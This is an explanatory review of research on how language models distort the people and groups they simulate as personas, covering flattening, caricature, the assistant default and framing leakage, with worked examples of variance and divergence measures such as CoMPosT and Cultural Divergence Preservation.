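# How language models distort the people and groups they are asked to speak for

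## How a language model speaks for someone, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, estimating at each step which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most people ask them for information or help with a task, but a model can also answer in the role of someone else, such as an average voter, a seventy-year-old farmer, a named author or a relative who has died.

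Researchers and companies already use models this way. A survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a model can fill in the same questionnaire in minutes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe product teams, marketers and policy analysts who question simulated people before they commit money to a plan. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) imagine a chat program that would let grandchildren ask for a grandparent's advice long after the grandparent has died.

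A *persona* is the description of a person or group that researchers give the model. A *simulated respondent* is a model answering questions in the role of a persona. Its answers usually read well, and they read just as well when the real person would have answered differently.

### Many voices, then one

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of books, news articles, code and web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches a model about people as well as grammar. One of its examples is a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to account for what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, continuing a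 speech by Barack Obama takes some working model of Obama.

Developers call the product of this first phase a base model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe it as a mixture of speakers. The distribution it approximates is:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

Here *c* is the text so far and *u* is what comes next. The hidden variable *z* stands for everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as beliefs, goals and mood. Suppose that, given the text so far, there is a 70% chance that the writer is a nurse and a 30% chance that the writer is a patient. If the nurse would use the word "discharge" next 20% of the time and the patient 5% of the time, the mixture gives the word a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 15.5%. More context shifts the odds, and a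 long enough text leaves only speakers who closely resemble one particular person. This is an idealized account, which holds to the extent that the training text represents how people really write, and that is doubtful for people who write little.

In the second phase, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant, and reinforce replies they judge helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues propose that this selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, "the Assistant". They consider this idea a useful mental model but say they are unsure how complete it is.

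Some evidence for this comes from the models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded that activity in three openly available models as they played 275 roles, then looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models it ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to figures such as a reviewer or a consultant. The models' ordinary replies were almost at the consultant end of that direction, but well inside the range on the other main directions. The traits closest to the ordinary replies included "calm" and "methodical" in one model and "patient" and "diplomatic" in another, while "flippant" and "petty" were among the farthest. When told to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the job but still identified themselves as an AI.

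The *assistant default* is the set of opinions, tone and competence that a model shows when it has no persona. Post-training largely shapes this default, which tends to show through any role the model plays. A model playing a sixteen-year-old who is failing chemistry may still balance the equation and answer politely in full sentences. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, suggest that such a model may be performing a "second-order simulation", in which the Assistant character plays the teenager. They also allow that post-training may just make the model's output less random, without an Assistant character playing the role, and nobody has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

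Whatever the mechanism, post-training can make models worse at giving answers in set proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test of this ability, with error measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline, the error was 24% for the base model, then 32%, 41% and 44% after successive stages of post-training. The base models also sampled poorly, so post-training worsened an existing weakness.

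The effect of post-training also depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025), a comparison of 13 base models with their post-trained versions, found that post-training made models better at simulating answers to questions on which people mostly agree. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the post-trained versions did worse than the base models.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found, however, that post-trained models are generally better than base models at stating outright what percentage of a group would choose each answer. So post-trained models keep at least some knowledge of how people differ, and the loss appears when they have to act as those people one after another. Kang and colleagues conclude that researchers should simulate people with base models. Because base models wander off topic and can lose track of a speaker's aims in long conversations,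 Kang and colleagues propose having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose among them.

### Three ways to make a model take on a role

The simplest method is the persona prompt, a sentence or paragraph describing the person the model should answer as, such as a 45-year-old Protestant woman in Ohio with two children and a high-school diploma. Researchers put the same question to hundreds of these personas and combine the answers into a simulated population. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits fit an enormous number of people, so the Ohio woman may be a nurse in one run and unemployed in the next. They don't count this as an error in the model, since the experimenter has in effect drawn two different women from the same description. Adding each new fact to the prompt keeps her the same person, and starting from a long life story has roughly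 the same effect.

The second method puts a real person's own data into the prompt to create a *digital twin*, a simulated respondent based on that one person. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave the model each full transcript, about 6,500 words per person. A score of 1.0 meant that the twin matched the person's answers as closely as the person did when asked again two weeks later. On a long-running US attitude survey, the interview twins scored 0.83 and twins built only from demographic facts scored 0.74, a smaller gap than one might expect from two hours of conversation.

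Kinzinger and Hartmann built their own twins from a German household panel with more than 900 answers per person. The twins became more accurate as more answers were added to the prompt, but the gains shrank once it held the most informative three-quarters of the answers.

When there is too much material to fit in a prompt, a search program can pick out the relevant passages for each question. Wellyanto and colleagues did this with ten years of private messages belonging to one of the paper's authors. The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two anonymous partners and had to say which was the author. They picked the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

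The third method is further training, or fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. The training text can come from one person's messages or from a whole group's answers. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) mentions a method by Suh and colleagues that trains a model until the spread of its answers matches that of a human subpopulation. Binz and colleagues trained a model named Centaur on ten million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments.

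Wellyanto and colleagues cite an experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning a model on a person's messages better reproduced their everyday chat style, while searching an archive better reproduced their opinions and preferences. If that holds up, a simulation that sounds more like someone may be less accurate about what they think.

### Four distortions

*Flattening* is a loss of real variety. A model asked for the views of fifty retired teachers on phones in schools may return fifty versions of one moderate paragraph. Variety can also be lost between groups, as when simulated Danes and Kenyans answer alike. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the loss between groups, so results on flattening may not be comparable across papers.

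*Caricature* means exaggerating what sets a person or group apart, beyond what real data show. A simulated environmentalist who brings up the climate when asked about favourite films is a caricature, even if real environmentalists care more about the climate than other people.

The assistant default, in the shape of the chemistry student with perfect manners, is the third distortion.

The fourth is *framing leakage*, in which information in the prompt signals the answer the asker expects and so shifts the simulated view. A simulated resident may think better of the new bus lanes if the question begins "Do you agree that the bus lanes have been a success?" Real people respond to leading questions too, but a leading question can also change who the model is simulating, because the model has no fixed individual to draw on and infers one from the whole prompt, including the question.

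Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, illustrate this with a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may make the man a serious athlete if the coach talks technically about exercise, and less active if the coach keeps to generalities. Comparing how satisfied the two men are is then a poor way to compare the coaches. Similarly, Gui and Toubia (2025) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that raising a product's price in the prompt also raised the price the simulated customer remembered paying last time.

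### How flattening and caricature occur together

Splitting the variance shows that a model can flatten people, making them too alike, and caricature them, making them too different, at the same time. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, divides exactly into two parts for any population made up of groups. The between-group part measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average, and the within-group part measures how far individuals lie from their own group's average. Chen and colleagues use the ratio of the between-group part to the total, called eta-squared. It runs from 0, where knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the answer, to 1, where the group completely determines it.

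In a made-up example, two groups of equal size answer a question on a seven-point scale. Real members of the first group average 3, those of the second average 5, and the variance within each group is 2. The overall mean is 4 and each group's mean is 1 away from it, so the between-group variance is 1. The total variance is 3, and group membership explains a third of it. The table compares these real people with four made-up models.

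| | Group means | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Total | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Wider gap only | 2 and 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| Narrower groups only | 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Wider gap and narrower groups | 2 and 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 95% |
| No gap | 4 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The model with a wider gap and narrower groups both flattens and caricatures. It puts the groups twice as far apart as they really are, and almost everybody within each group agrees. If real people's answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower group outscores a random member of the upper group about one time in six. In this model, that almost never happens. The model with no gap has the opposite fault of erasing the difference between the groups.

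Every row of the table has the same overall average of 4, so all four models would pass a check on the average. Checking the total variance doesn't reveal much either, because the model with both faults has more variance than real people do. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured *over-determination*, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same traits determine real people's answers. They found that, in practice, this measure ranked models differently from a measure of lost variance.

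Real models show gaps of this size. Chen and colleagues found that in US survey data, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks. In the models' answers the figure reached about 67%, and larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as a small one. Chen and colleagues interpret this result as the opposite of flattening, but the table gives reason for caution, because the share also rises when groups merely become too uniform. Their separate finding that models widen the gaps between segments of the population two- to fourfold is better evidence that exaggeration plays a part.

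Grief-Albert and colleagues found both faults in the same models. They asked three base models and their post-trained versions to answer 59 questions on economic opinion in the role of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained versions roughly doubled them. The post-trained versions' written answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared word pairs. These were open models of modest size. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading models because developers do not release their base versions.

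### From present views to considered ones

Some people want a simulation to show what a person or community would approve of if they were better informed and had thought carefully, as well as their current opinions. Such approval is called *reflective endorsement*, and estimating it from evidence about present views is called *extrapolation*.

In a well-known statement of the idea, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish we were. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would have asked for B had he known, so in that sense he wants B. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, because Fred would readily accept it once it was explained. He would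 accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him as he is now.

Any such procedure needs an input, which for Yudkowsky is knowledge about the person, perhaps a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind. Extrapolation therefore starts from a description of present views, so that description needs to be accurate. A simulation that erases or doubles the gap between two communities' views gives the wrong starting point for estimating what they would agree on.

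Extra information does not fix this kind of error. Suppose Fred collects old boxes, likes the look of box A and has no interest in diamonds. A simulation that assumes Fred wants what people like him usually want will choose box B for him, and certain information that the diamond is in box B will only strengthen that choice.

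## Sixteen demographic groups compared with their own members

Checking a simulated group requires the group's own answers. Outsiders' guesses also help, because a model may be repeating what other people think of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected both for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

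### Members, outsiders and models

The study covers 16 identities in the United States: three racial groups, three genders, Black and White men and women, three generations, and people with impaired vision, with attention deficit disorder or with no disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also recruited 100 outsiders per identity, who answered as they imagined a member would, bringing the total to 3,200 participants.

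Four models then answered in the same roles, 100 times per identity, after the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralising replies from the training dialogues. The researchers ran them in the summer of 2023.

One question was about the experience of being a member, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Others covered political topics on which a large election survey showed that identity made the most difference. There were also judgement tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive. Everyone answered in their own words, and the researchers deleted phrases like "as a woman" so that these would not account for the results.

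They then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. In one of their six measures, a program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model answer, they found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider, and tested whether the outsiders' were reliably nearer. The other measures used shared words, average distances and positions on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 tests per question. The table shows the number of tests in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders. It includes only the personas for which this was true in a majority of tests on at least one type of question.

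| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

When asked to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 responded to a question about immigration by explaining that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted writer imagining blindness might well mention this, but a blind person with opinions on border policy has less reason to. The judgement tasks showed no such effect, because neither people's nor models' answers changed much with identity.

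All six measures score the same answers, so 18 out of 24 amounts to far fewer than 18 independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues often found no significant difference between members and outsiders, and in those cases it matters little which group a model is closer to.

Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read 800 of the human answers about life in America and judged that a language model had written 32 of them. Among the answers about being a woman, the researcher attributed none of the 100 by women and 8 of the 100 by outsiders to a model. The figures were 2 and 6 for non-binary people, but 5 and 0 for men. A search for the nearest answer will tend to match a model's text with text from another model, so the models' answers may resemble those of outsiders partly because some outsiders used chatbots.

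The result on variety is much firmer. All four models gave less varied answers than the group's members on every question, by nearly all of the four measures. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they". The comparison on the five-point scale is not quite fair, because people placed their own answers on it while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But the three measures based on the text alone also show less variety in the models' answers.

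### Why a label may call up outsiders' talk

Wang and colleagues argue that both faults follow from how developers train language models. They say the models resemble outsiders because online text rarely records who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, it is often about the group, and outsiders may have written it as easily as members. A prompt that names the group therefore draws on what people write about it, whether or not they belong to it.

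If so, the effect should be largest for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, while other people often discuss non-binary and blind people. This fits the table, but they offer it as a hypothesis and have no count of who writes about whom.

They did test one consequence. Names appear beside online text more often than group labels do, so using a name should lead a model to draw on more text written by members of the group. Replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre" usually moved the answers of Black personas part of the way towards those of real members, though not for Black men on Llama-2. Names helped White personas less. The prompt's wording also changed, to "You are Darnell Pierre. Speak exactly like you are Darnell Pierre". This may explain some of the effect, since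 GPT-3.5 was sensitive to that kind of rewording in a separate check. Names also can't help with blind or non-binary personas, because they don't indicate either trait.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what models can learn. People often say who they are in online memoirs, support forums and interviews, and a model can learn a speaker's identity from these passages without a label. Instructing a model to speak from someone's perspective may be an especially poor way to draw on this material, because the text that follows such an instruction is usually an imitation.

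*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way to create personas. The researchers had base models answer open-ended interview questions about a person's life, and used a second model to reject answers that contradicted earlier ones. The resulting life stories averaged about 2,500 tokens. The researchers used each story as a persona and asked what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, a subject on which members and outsiders are known to differ. For example, American partisans overestimate how willing the other side is to subvert democracy.

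Earlier kinds of persona reproduced these gaps poorly. The long stories reduced the distance between the spread of the model's answers and that of real respondents by up to 87% on a standard measure. Partisans write about themselves online far more than most groups do, but the result still suggests that much of the problem comes from the label.

### Does training on likely answers remove variety?

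The explanation for flattening is that the training objective rewards the likelier text, which discourages a wide range of answers. As stated, this does not follow. Suppose 60% of writers finish a sentence one way and 40% another. If a model gives the common ending probability *q*, its average training penalty is:

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.67, when *q* is exactly 0.6. A model that gave the common ending 95% would have a penalty of 1.23. So the objective rewards getting the proportions right, and a model that met it perfectly would reproduce all the variety in its training text. Wang and colleagues sampled words at random according to the models' estimated probabilities, rather than always choosing the likeliest word, which would remove variety.

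Later training is a plausible cause of the lost variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 questions, sampling ten answers to each. The base version's answers fell into 9.26 distinct clusters on average, and the trained version's into 3.58. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that a Llama-3 base model was about three times as diverse as its trained version, but that the trained version's answers scored about six times higher on quality.

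Pre-training may still be partly responsible. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already close to paraphrases of one another after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. Later stages added little. To test whether the first stage creates this sameness or only reveals it, they trained a base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. The model still developed favourite metaphors for the subjects they later tested, although none of the 30 examples dealt with those subjects.

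They next added one odd food metaphor for each test subject, including one that called time a sandwich. The model did not pick it up and still called time a river in 48% of its attempts. It learned the sandwich metaphor once it was repeated five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the favourites are latent in the base model and that instruction training brings them out. They also report that a phrase's frequency in the training text does not by itself predict whether it becomes a favourite, so the favourites do not simply reflect what people usually write.

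The disagreement with *The Alignment Tax* may be partly about measurement, because that study grouped answers by shared word pairs and so could count two paraphrases as different answers. Either way, Wang and colleagues were right that the models flatten groups, but they blamed the objective too much. Their study included no plain base model, so it could not have separated the effect of the objective from that of later training. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored lacks the moralising, but its developers still trained it on dialogues.

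Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4, but this did not restore the variety. GPT-4 matched people on the number of unusual words only at 1.4, where its text became nonsense, and it still fell short on the other three measures.

### Identity as a fixed essence

The third concern would remain even if a simulation were accurate. Prompting a model with an identity assumes that the identity is what makes the answer different. Wang and colleagues call the result essentialising, because it treats a social identity as rigid and innate. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when asked to comment on a friend's social media post as a Black woman, and it used "Hey buddy" when asked to comment as a White man.

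Survey researchers also sort people by race and gender, but a respondent who ticks "Black" and "woman" still draws on the rest of her life when she answers, while a model prompted with those two words has no other information about her. Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers differed more between identities than people's answers did. Other researchers had already formally measured this kind of caricature. In a small trial on holiday preferences, reminding the models that being a Black woman was "only one part of your identity" made little visible difference.

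The concern is hard to dismiss when the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, because other prompts do that just as well. The researchers asked for reactions to three invented situations, such as an app for renting other people's personalities, and compared demographic personas with ones based on political leanings, astrological signs, Myers-Briggs personality types and short random biographies. On every model, some other type of persona produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic ones. The random biographies produced the widest range on three of the four models, partly because details from the biographies turned up in the answers.

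### Replacing participants or supplementing them

Wang and colleagues accept some uses of identity prompts. They distinguish between using a model in place of participants and using it alongside them, for instance to pilot a questionnaire before real people see it. They also accept that a simulation may be defensible where a study would cost too much or expose participants to distressing material. In such cases they recommend using names, more varied sampling or non-demographic personas to reduce the harm.

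They think the harm of replacing people with a model depends on the question. It is worst when an answer has authority only if it comes from a member of the group, as with what it is like to be non-binary. They worry less about using a model to label offensive messages in a data set too large for people to label, and less still about brainstorming. Their objection is partly historical, because carers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment where many autistic people would have preferred accommodation and less stigma. A model whose answers resemble those of outsiders would continue that pattern while making it look as if the group had been consulted.

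Better models would not fully answer this objection, because even if a simulation matched a group's answers perfectly, its users would still have decided not to ask the group. Wang and colleagues predict on technical grounds that newer models will have the same faults, but they limit this prediction to models trained in the usual way on online text. They make no claim about a model trained on text that records who wrote it.

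### Newer models

None of the later studies described here asked outsiders to imitate a group, so it is unclear whether newer models still sound more like outsiders than like members. There is more evidence on variety and on the overuse of identity.

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, including their average day and their values. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions with four descriptions of each person, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas. Using a statistical method adapted from *Marked Personas* (2023), they identified the words that most distinguished each racial group's personas from the White ones.

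For Hispanic personas the list included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", and for Black personas "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta". The Asian list had "immigrant" and "kimchi", while real Asian participants stood out for words like "math", "anime" and "student". Race remained prominent even with the full profile. The portraits were also flattering, which can make a stereotype harder to notice. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 for positive tone, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants.

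The loss of variety was uneven. The table gives the scores for personas described by race alone. A higher score means that answers within the group differ more in meaning.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| African American or Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

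The formula printed in the paper cannot produce values much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores are presumably rescaled and mainly useful for comparison with one another. Race-only prompts also put the models at a disadvantage, because every Asian persona gets the same description while the real participants are different people. That cannot explain why the White personas were so much more varied, since their description was equally bare. Across all groups, the full profile raised the models' average score only from 1.621 to 1.713, while people averaged 1.910.

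Other studies found similar distortions. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that non-binary personas described themselves in less varied and more stereotyped language, while male personas were among the most varied. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' self-descriptions and biographies were not in English, against at most 0.8% for any other racial group. On opinion questions, White personas were furthest from the real group, and White was also the group that came out closest to outsiders in 23 of 24 tests in 2023. Giskard's *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and found over 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes, many of them common to every model. It tested stories rather than survey answers, but models can draw on the same associations when they answer as a persona.

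*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of traits such as race, gender and sexuality. The models rated historically marginalised groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. The distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for the variation within the human ratings.

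The models were also less faithful for some groups than for others. Khan and colleagues calculated the ratio of accuracy between subgroups and applied a four-fifths threshold, like the one US regulators use to screen for hiring discrimination. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

These harsh ratings and the glowing self-descriptions in *A Tale of Two Identities* came from different models and tasks, but the same model could plausibly portray a warm, resilient Black woman when told to be her and still rate Black women below White men when asked to judge them. A researcher who checked only the tone of the personas would miss the bias in the ratings.

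## Two measures of caricature, for written opinions and for national surveys

Wang and colleagues paid 3,200 people to find out how far simulated groups differ from real ones. Researchers usually turn to simulation because they can't afford to pay so many people, so a test that needs no human answers would be useful. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced one for written opinions, and it became the starting point for later work on caricature in simulations.

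Until then, researchers mostly judged a simulation by whether it reproduced a known human result or seemed believable. Reproducing a known result is weak evidence that a simulation will be accurate on new questions, and the model may have read the result during training. Believability is a poor guide because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they rarely meet.

### Scoring comments against the model's own defaults

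The name *CoMPosT* stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four choices that define a simulation. Suppose a researcher asks GPT-4 to write a comment about reading guitar music that a nonbinary person might post to an online forum. The forum is the context, GPT-4 is the model, the nonbinary person is the persona and guitar music is the topic.

Cheng and colleagues took their idea of caricature from a 1975 essay by David Perkins, which held that a caricature must distort a face but leave it recognizable. They therefore gave each simulation two scores, one for *individuation* (whether a reader could tell it apart from the model's default answers) and one for exaggeration.

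Both scores need reference text, which the model writes itself. For one set, the researchers replaced the persona in the prompt with "a person", so the model wrote comments about guitar music without a specific persona. For the other, they kept the persona and removed the topic, so the model wrote comments as a nonbinary person with no assigned subject. They collected 100 comments of each kind.

To score individuation, they turned each comment into a list of numbers, as Wang and colleagues did with their answers. They trained a classifier on 80% of the nonbinary person's and the anonymous person's comments about guitar music, then used it to predict which of the two wrote each remaining comment. The score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

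To score exaggeration, they looked for words that were significantly more common in one set of reference comments than in the other. When the topic was how to dress for a funeral, the nonbinary persona's words included "gender" and "identity", and the topic's words included "deceased" and "colors". Averaging the numbers for each group of words, and subtracting one average from the other, gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. The researchers measured how closely the comments pointed along this axis (their cosine similarity, *s*) and rescaled the result:

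exaggeration = (*s*(persona and topic) − *s*(topic only)) / (*s*(persona only) − *s*(topic only))

A score of 0 means the comments are as much about the topic as an anonymous person's would be, and a score of 1 means they are no more about it than comments written with no topic. For example, if the three similarities in the formula were, in order, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

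In one response written as a nonbinary guitarist, GPT-4 described learning to read music as a way to express oneself beyond "the limits of gender", while its responses as male guitarists mostly praised a guide for its clear steps.

The individuation test has to come first because the exaggeration formula produces a score even when the persona has had no effect. Comments written without a topic always differ from comments written with one, so there is always an axis to measure along. For the persona "man" and the topic of how to know whether you love someone, the axis ran from words like "happiness" and "feelings" to words like "laptop" and "battery", because GPT-4 wrote electronics reviews when simulating a man without a topic. A comment's position on that axis is little evidence of how the model portrays men. If the classifier can't tell the man's comments from anyone else's, the simulation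 has no distinguishing features to exaggerate, and a score above 0 only means that the comments drifted off the topic.

Passing the test shows only that there is a difference for the exaggeration score to measure. The simulation might not be a caricature, because groups really do hold different opinions on some topics.

### Which personas and topics came out worst

Cheng and colleagues ran their main experiments only on GPT-4 because they found that older and open models wrote unrealistic comments. They used 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and the neutral "person". In a forum setting, the personas commented on 30 topics from the how-to site WikiHow and the debate site ProCon.org, with a general and a more specific version of each. In an interview setting, they gave open-ended answers to 30 contentious questions from Pew Research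 Center surveys.

Every persona passed the individuation test. Men and women were the hardest to distinguish in the forum, and every persona scored above 0.95 in the interview. The interview answers varied less, which made them easier to classify, so a model can score higher on individuation by flattening a group. Since almost everything passed, the personas differed mainly in their exaggeration scores.

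In the forum, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. The list for the interview was nearly the same, with an 80-year-old in place of the Black persona. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, philosophy and religion produced the most caricature. The researchers then narrowed the topic of health in five steps, ending with questions such as what had helped most during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topic became narrower, presumably because a vague topic gives the model little to discuss apart from the persona.

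A simulation can score low on exaggeration and still be stereotyped. The women GPT-4 simulated scored low, yet when given no topic they wrote about their new vacuum cleaners. The formula compares a simulated woman's comment about holidays with those vacuum-cleaner reviews, so most comments about holidays will look harmless. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A bigger limitation is that neither score uses writing by real people. Some nonbinary guitarists may well mention gender when they write about music, and the exaggeration score can't show whether GPT-4's guitarists mention it too often. The prompt may also encourage GPT-4 to mention gender, since a writer who describes someone only as "a nonbinary person" usually has a reason for doing so. Cheng and colleagues are careful to call the result "susceptibility to caricature", and it is best read as a warning that a simulation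 needs checking against real people.

The scores seem reproducible. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test and came within 0.06 of the original results on average, compared with 0.23 for their baseline. The ranking of personas also holds up fairly well on newer models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas, like the nonbinary ones, had an unusually distinctive vocabulary and little variety. Context mattered there too, as presenting the persona's traits as interview questions and answers reduced the stereotyping. A small model, OLMo-2-7B, did better than one ten times its size.

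Cheng and colleagues suggested giving personas more sides to their character. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested a similar idea by turning respondents to a US election survey into users of a simulated social network. With full personas, the users split almost completely by party. Adding non-political details to the personas did not reduce this polarization, but removing a few openly partisan statements, such as which politicians a user loves or hates, raised ties between the parties to near the level in real Twitter networks. Those real networks consist of legislators and people who follow politicians, so ordinary users may mix even more. The personas kept their ideology throughout, which suggests that a few emphatic statements can outweigh the rest of a description.

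### Distances between real and simulated answers

With surveys, unlike with *CoMPosT*, researchers have real answers to compare against the simulated ones. They usually score a simulated survey by its distance from the real one, and there are several common ways to measure that distance.

Suppose 60% of real people choose "agree" on a five-point scale and 40% choose "strongly agree". One simulation wrongly moves 20% of people from "agree" to "neutral", and another moves them to "strongly disagree".

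- *Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change, which is 0.2 for both simulations.
- *Wasserstein distance* also counts how many steps each answer would have to move. It is 0.2 for the first simulation and 0.6 for the second.
- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each set of answers with the average of the two sets. It is about 0.11 for both simulations.

For two sets of answers *p* and *r*, with *m* as their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

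JS(*p*, *r*) = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *r* log₂(*r* / *m*)

The sums run over the answer options. The result is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when they share no options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends Wasserstein distance for agree–disagree scales because Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the choice of distance is often arbitrary and that nobody can tell whether a value is large without a baseline.

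### Cultural Divergence Preservation

Chae and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon formula for a different comparison. An ordinary accuracy score compares simulated Kenyans with real Kenyans. Chae and colleagues compare simulated Kenyans with the average of all the simulated countries, to see how far apart the simulated countries are. For each question they average the countries' answers, giving every country equal weight, and then compute:

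CD = the mean of JS(country's answers, average of all countries), over all countries and questions

CDP = CD of the simulation / CD of the real survey

CD stands for cultural divergence and CDP for Cultural Divergence Preservation. A CDP of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Values below 100% indicate flattening, and values above 100% indicate caricature.

If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement, the average is 50% and each country's divergence from it is about 0.0073. If a simulation has 20% and 80% agreeing, the divergence rises to 0.0731 and the CDP is 1,002%. If it has 45% and 55%, the divergence falls to 0.0018 and the CDP is 25%. The table adds four more made-up simulations of the same two countries.

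| Simulation | Country A agrees | Country B agrees | Average error per country | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 60% | none | 100% |
| Gap tripled | 20% | 80% | 20 points | 1,002% |
| Gap halved | 45% | 55% | 5 points | 25% |
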